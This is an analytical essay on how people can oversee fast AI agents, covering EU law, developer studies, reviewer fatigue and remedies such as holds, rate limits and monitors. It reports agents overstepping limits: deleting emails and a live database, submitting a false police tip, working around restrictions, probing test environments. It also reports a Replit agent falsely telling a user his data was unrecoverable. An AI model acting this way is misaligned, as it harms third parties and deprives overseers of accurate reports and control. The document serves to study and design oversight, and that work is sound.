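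The manager's spare time disappears if five reports arrive at 2 p.m. Each takes 95 minutes to check, decide on and correct, so the total is

30 + 5 × 95 = 505 minutes,

against the same 180. The inequality therefore has to hold for everything a person must review, not just for one item at a time.

Even a person who understands the problem may be unable to act quickly enough. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, mention an alignment director at Meta who watched her agent delete all her emails. She wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

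### The stop button in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

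A stop button shortens only the last of the four steps. It is useful if the overseer has already had time to notice the problem, understand it and decide to intervene. Imagine a recruitment agent that sends two rejection letters a second to 500 applicants. It finishes in

500 ÷ 2 = 250 seconds,

or just over four minutes. An overseer who needs five minutes to notice that it has rejected everyone over 50 will press the button after the last letter has gone.

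The Article sets no minimum time for any step, but it requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. This gives regulators grounds to expect such an agent to hold its letters for a day. If a system identifies someone remotely by their face or another biometric feature, the Article already requires at least two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities.

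*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. This is a fair criticism of the stop button, but a less convincing one of the duty to design for oversight, because a provider can meet that duty by building in a delay.

The larger gap is in coverage, because Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that agents don't necessarily count as high-risk. The classification depends mainly on the system's purpose. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) classify agents that screen job applicants as high-risk, but list only other duties for agents that write and deploy code. An agent that tidies a company's shared drive would usually fall outside Article 14, however fast it deletes files. Nannini, Smith and colleagues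 also found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments that received final approval in June. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

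### How developers supervise coding agents

People can review an agent's work before it acts, while it acts or afterwards. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, June 2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers about how they do this. The interviews, held in July and August 2025, lasted about an hour each. Twelve of the developers used agents every day, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

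Developers did much of the oversight work before the agent started. They listed things it must never delete, agreed on a plan with it, and divided large tasks into parts that they could test separately. Some spent a lot of time on this, while others kept the default settings. One had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave a project entirely to an agent, because the agent would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one.

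In a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most never looked at its reasoning, and those who did only glanced at it. The researchers suspect that the tasks were too small and quick to make watching worthwhile. Developers sometimes noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting the agent partway through often didn't work, so one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

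Most of the discussion was about reviewing the agent's work afterwards. Developers had found several ways to avoid reading everything. They checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes. If the code passed its tests, they took it to be correct. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

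A test checks only the cases that somebody thought of. An online shop's discount program might correctly take 10 per cent off €100, but charge minus €20 when a customer combines three 40 per cent vouchers. Such shortcuts reduce the time for understanding, which makes the inequality easier to satisfy, but a developer who hasn't understood a change may approve a bad one. Not every developer took them, and one who worked on a larger system read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly what the code did.

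The study is good evidence that experienced people use these shortcuts, but it doesn't show how many mistakes they miss as a result. The division into before, during and after comes partly from the interview questions. Agents can now work alone for much longer than they could in 2025, which makes both watching them and reviewing their work harder than it was for these developers.

### Tired reviewers and full queues

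Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents makes people worse at it. Their paper is a position paper that draws on decades of research into automation, and its argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent repeatedly asks its user for permission, and most requests are harmless.
2. The user gets used to approving them and stops reading closely, which is known as approval fatigue.
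3. Because the agent does the work, the user gets less practice and loses the skill needed to spot mistakes.
4. If developers use approvals to train the agent, it may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careless approval more likely.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The better a machine works, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for its rare failures.

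Research in several fields has found that people pay less attention after many similar alerts, but there is little direct evidence that people who supervise agents permanently lose skill. The paper relies partly on users' own reports and on studies of other tasks, such as one that measured brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. The effect on training is a hypothesis. Fatigue is also easier to fix than lost skill, since a break may restore attention but won't teach a developer a programming language they never learned.

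Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan already under way. This is a real difference, but some of the developers in the interviews had still adapted, by giving agents smaller tasks.

Whatever happens to a reviewer's skill, a long enough queue will defeat them. Reid's group at the Gradient Institute, which wrote its August report for the Australian government, calls this "oversight saturation". Suppose 40 agents each send six requests an hour to one reviewer, who needs a minute for each. The reviewer gets through 60 of the 240 requests an hour, so the queue grows by 180. After eight hours it contains

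8 × 180 = 1,440 requests,

or 24 hours of work. The reviewer can keep the queue empty only by spending 15 seconds on each request. To the company, this may look like efficiency. As Reid and colleagues point out, oversight can be saturated long before a failure gets through and reveals it. Their analysis is conceptual, so it doesn't show how common this is.

They recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or hire more reviewers. They would also test reviewers by planting known errors. For example, if reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors when they have plenty of time but only 20 during a normal working day, the workload accounts for 25 of the misses. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planted errors, but warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people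 may start working to score well on the tests. For example, a reviewer might learn to recognise the planted errors and still miss real ones.

### Who takes the blame

Some critics worry that the overseer will become a "liability sponge", someone whose main function is to take the blame when the system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes a similar position as a "moral crumple zone". The term compares the person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person protects the technology and the company behind it rather than the people inside.

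Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber over the Tempe crash, but the employee behind the wheel pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She is only partly an example of a liability sponge, because an attentive driver would probably have had time to brake. It would be much less fair to blame a reviewer for approving a bad request if the company had assigned them 240 requests an hour, which leaves 15 seconds for each. The company set that pace and should be held responsible for the result.

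The four steps help tell the cases apart. An overseer can reasonably share the blame if they had enough time, the necessary information and the power to intervene. Reid and colleagues therefore want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools and roll back its actions. A reviewer who can only click "approve" can't do much for safety but is still on record as having given approval.

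### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. According to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), its task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was a police page about unsolved murders. The model filled in the page's form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description in the area at the time, and asked the police to get in touch.

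Hutchinson (2026), in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, gives the dates:

| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July, 11:27 p.m. | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The police website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a homicide investigator. The police haven't explained why it went to spam. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems true of the outcome, but it was partly luck, because a detective who had received the tip might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist.

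Machine speed had little to do with the error. According to Hutchinson, Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. A model that typed at human speed would have followed the same instructions and could have sent the same tip. Speed helps explain why nobody stopped it. An agent can fill in and submit a form within seconds, and a company that runs very large numbers of such tasks can't have a person watch each one.

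The volume of records doesn't account for the 72 days, however. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems. A first scan covered about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model read, wrote and did) and picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person who spent a minute on each of those would need

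9,200,000 minutes ÷ 60 ÷ 2,000 working hours per year ≈ 77 years.

Anthropic began this wider search after finding a new incident in August and published the results on 9 September, so the search took less than six weeks. Someone could evidently have used software to look for submitted forms well before September. The nine-day delay between discovering the tip and telling the police was purely organisational. Anthropic may have spent some of that time investigating the case, and it also briefed the White House, but it could have sent the police a short warning without waiting for either.

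The delay was therefore mainly the organisation's fault. The agent's speed and the number of its tasks made live supervision impractical, but Anthropic knew about both in advance and could have prevented the tip by sending the model to copies of web pages instead of real ones.

### Limits on permissions and rate

The simplest remedy is to make the harmful action impossible. A company can let an agent read files but not delete them, or fill in a form but not submit it. After the incidents, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. People set limits like these before the agent runs, so they can take as much time as they need.

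Such limits are safer when they don't depend on the model's cooperation. A browser without a working submit button, for example, is harder to work around than a written instruction. The Associated Press reports another case in which an Anthropic model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before it submitted them. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents in its report to "persistence", in which a model that can't complete its task works around a restriction.

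The objection to limiting permissions is that an agent needs them to be useful. An agent that can't submit forms can't book a train ticket, and nobody can list every harmful action in advance. When several agents work together, one can also use another's permissions. Reid and colleagues describe the "confused deputy", an agent that has permission to do something and does it at the request of another agent that doesn't. They recommend checking whether the person in charge has authorised each such action.

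A rate limit restricts how often an agent may act, and so limits the damage before somebody responds:

maximum damage = actions per minute × minutes until someone stops the agent.

If the agent on the shared drive may delete only 10 files a minute, and its owner checks every 30 minutes and needs 5 minutes to respond, it can delete at most

10 × (30 + 5) = 350 files

instead of 5,000. The weakness of a rate limit is that it treats all actions as equally serious. One command can erase a whole database, and an agent that is allowed one command an hour can still send it. Stopping an agent may not be enough either, since it may have started others that continue without it. Reid's group therefore recommends that a shutdown should also stop these helpers, and that each should have a fixed lifespan in case it doesn't.

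### Holds before irreversible actions

A hold makes the agent wait for approval before it does something that nobody can undo. Unlike a pause in a stock market, it can last as long as the reviewer needs. The agent doesn't have to stop working in the meantime. Suppose it is moving a photo archive to a new drive and wants to delete duplicates at 12 points along the way. If it waits 20 minutes for an answer each time, the delays add up to

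12 × 20 minutes = 4 hours.

If an agent keeps copying and labelling photos while its 12 deletion requests wait, a person can review them all together at the end, and the delay may be only 20 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review because it interrupts people less often and shows them related actions side by side. The agent can continue only with steps that don't depend on an action awaiting approval, so if it has to free up space before it can copy anything else, it will have to wait.

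The most serious objection is approval fatigue. People who are asked to approve every action will approve them all, so holds have to be rare enough for people to take them seriously. Reid and colleagues would let software handle low-risk, reversible actions and send people only those that are irreversible, unusual or likely to have serious effects. But somebody has to sort the actions, and they can get it wrong. Submitting a form looks routine, and Anthropic's instructions didn't rule it out, but if the form sends a tip to the police, it can't be undone once an officer has read it.

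A reviewer can easily miss one bad deletion in a batch of 400. An approval can also go out of date. If a colleague edits a photo after the reviewer has approved deleting it, the agent should ask again. Some tasks can't wait for review. An agent that defends a network may have to disconnect a hacked computer immediately, because waiting until morning could do more harm than a mistaken disconnection.

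Designers can make reviewers think before approving, for instance by asking them to write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. This should make them less likely to adopt the agent's view automatically, but early evidence suggests users dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI. A company that competes on convenience therefore has a reason to leave such checks out.

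### Undo functions

An undo function lets the agent act immediately and gives people more time to correct its actions. A recycle bin does this for files, and an email program can delay each message by 30 seconds so that the sender can still cancel it. This is often the most convenient remedy for people, because they only have to deal with the actions that went wrong.

Undoing an AI agent's action can't always reverse its effects on other people. A company can restore a deleted customer record, but it can't make customers forget an insulting email. Undoing a mistake also gets harder as other work builds on it. If an agent corrupts an order database on Monday and nobody notices until Thursday, restoring Monday morning's copy will erase three days of genuine orders.

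People also have to know when they can undo an agent's action. In one of the incidents that Reid and colleagues cite, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a user's live database in 2025 and told him that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway and recovered it. An agent's account of the damage is therefore a poor basis for deciding what to do next, and an agent shouldn't have permission to delete the backups.

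Undo functions also don't help people notice a problem. A 30-day recycle bin gives someone enough time to notice that a document they open every week is missing, but not a tax record they need once a year.

### Automatic monitors

An automatic monitor is a program that checks an agent's actions as quickly as the agent takes them and passes selected cases to a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that the company now uses in its tests. It looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a testing environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs and ends the task, so the person it alerts has time to investigate.

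How much time this saves depends on the number of false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others produces

9 + 1,000 ≈ 1,009 alerts.

Reviewing the alerts at two minutes each takes about 34 hours, which is more than four people can do in an eight-hour day. If the monitor wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless actions, there are about 109 alerts, and one person can review them in under four hours. In both cases, one harmful action gets through unreviewed.

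Monitors can also fail in ways that such percentages don't measure. An AI agent carried out Anthropic's first search for break-ins, which covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search left out a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, so an incident from January 2026 came to light only in August, when staff were collecting records for an outside evaluator.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that courts judge an agent's conduct slowly and after the fact. They propose that software check each action against machine-readable legal rules as the agent takes it. This would work for a €500 spending limit, but a duty to take reasonable care is harder to check because somebody has to judge what is reasonable in each case. If another AI model makes that judgement, people will have to supervise that model as well.

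If an agent is too fast for people to follow, so is any monitor that runs at the same speed. A monitor based on a neural network may also be as hard to understand as the agent, even in slow motion. If both use similar models, they may make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues warn that AI judges can share errors with the systems they judge or agree with them too readily. Training an agent against a monitor's verdicts may also teach it to exploit the monitor's weaknesses. Adding a second monitor to watch the first raises the same problems.

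Monitors don't restore direct access to an agent's actions, but people can rely on a monitor without following every decision it makes if they know how often it fails. They can measure this at their own pace by testing it on actions whose correct classification they already know. A monitor is easier to test than an agent because its job is narrower. A rule that blocks every form submission is easy to understand and test. A model that looks for "suspicious" behaviour can catch things that no rule covers, but testers can measure its performance only on the kinds of misconduct they have thought of. For irreversible actions, it is therefore safer to combine the two, with a fixed rule that holds the action and a model that helps the reviewer decide which requests to read first.
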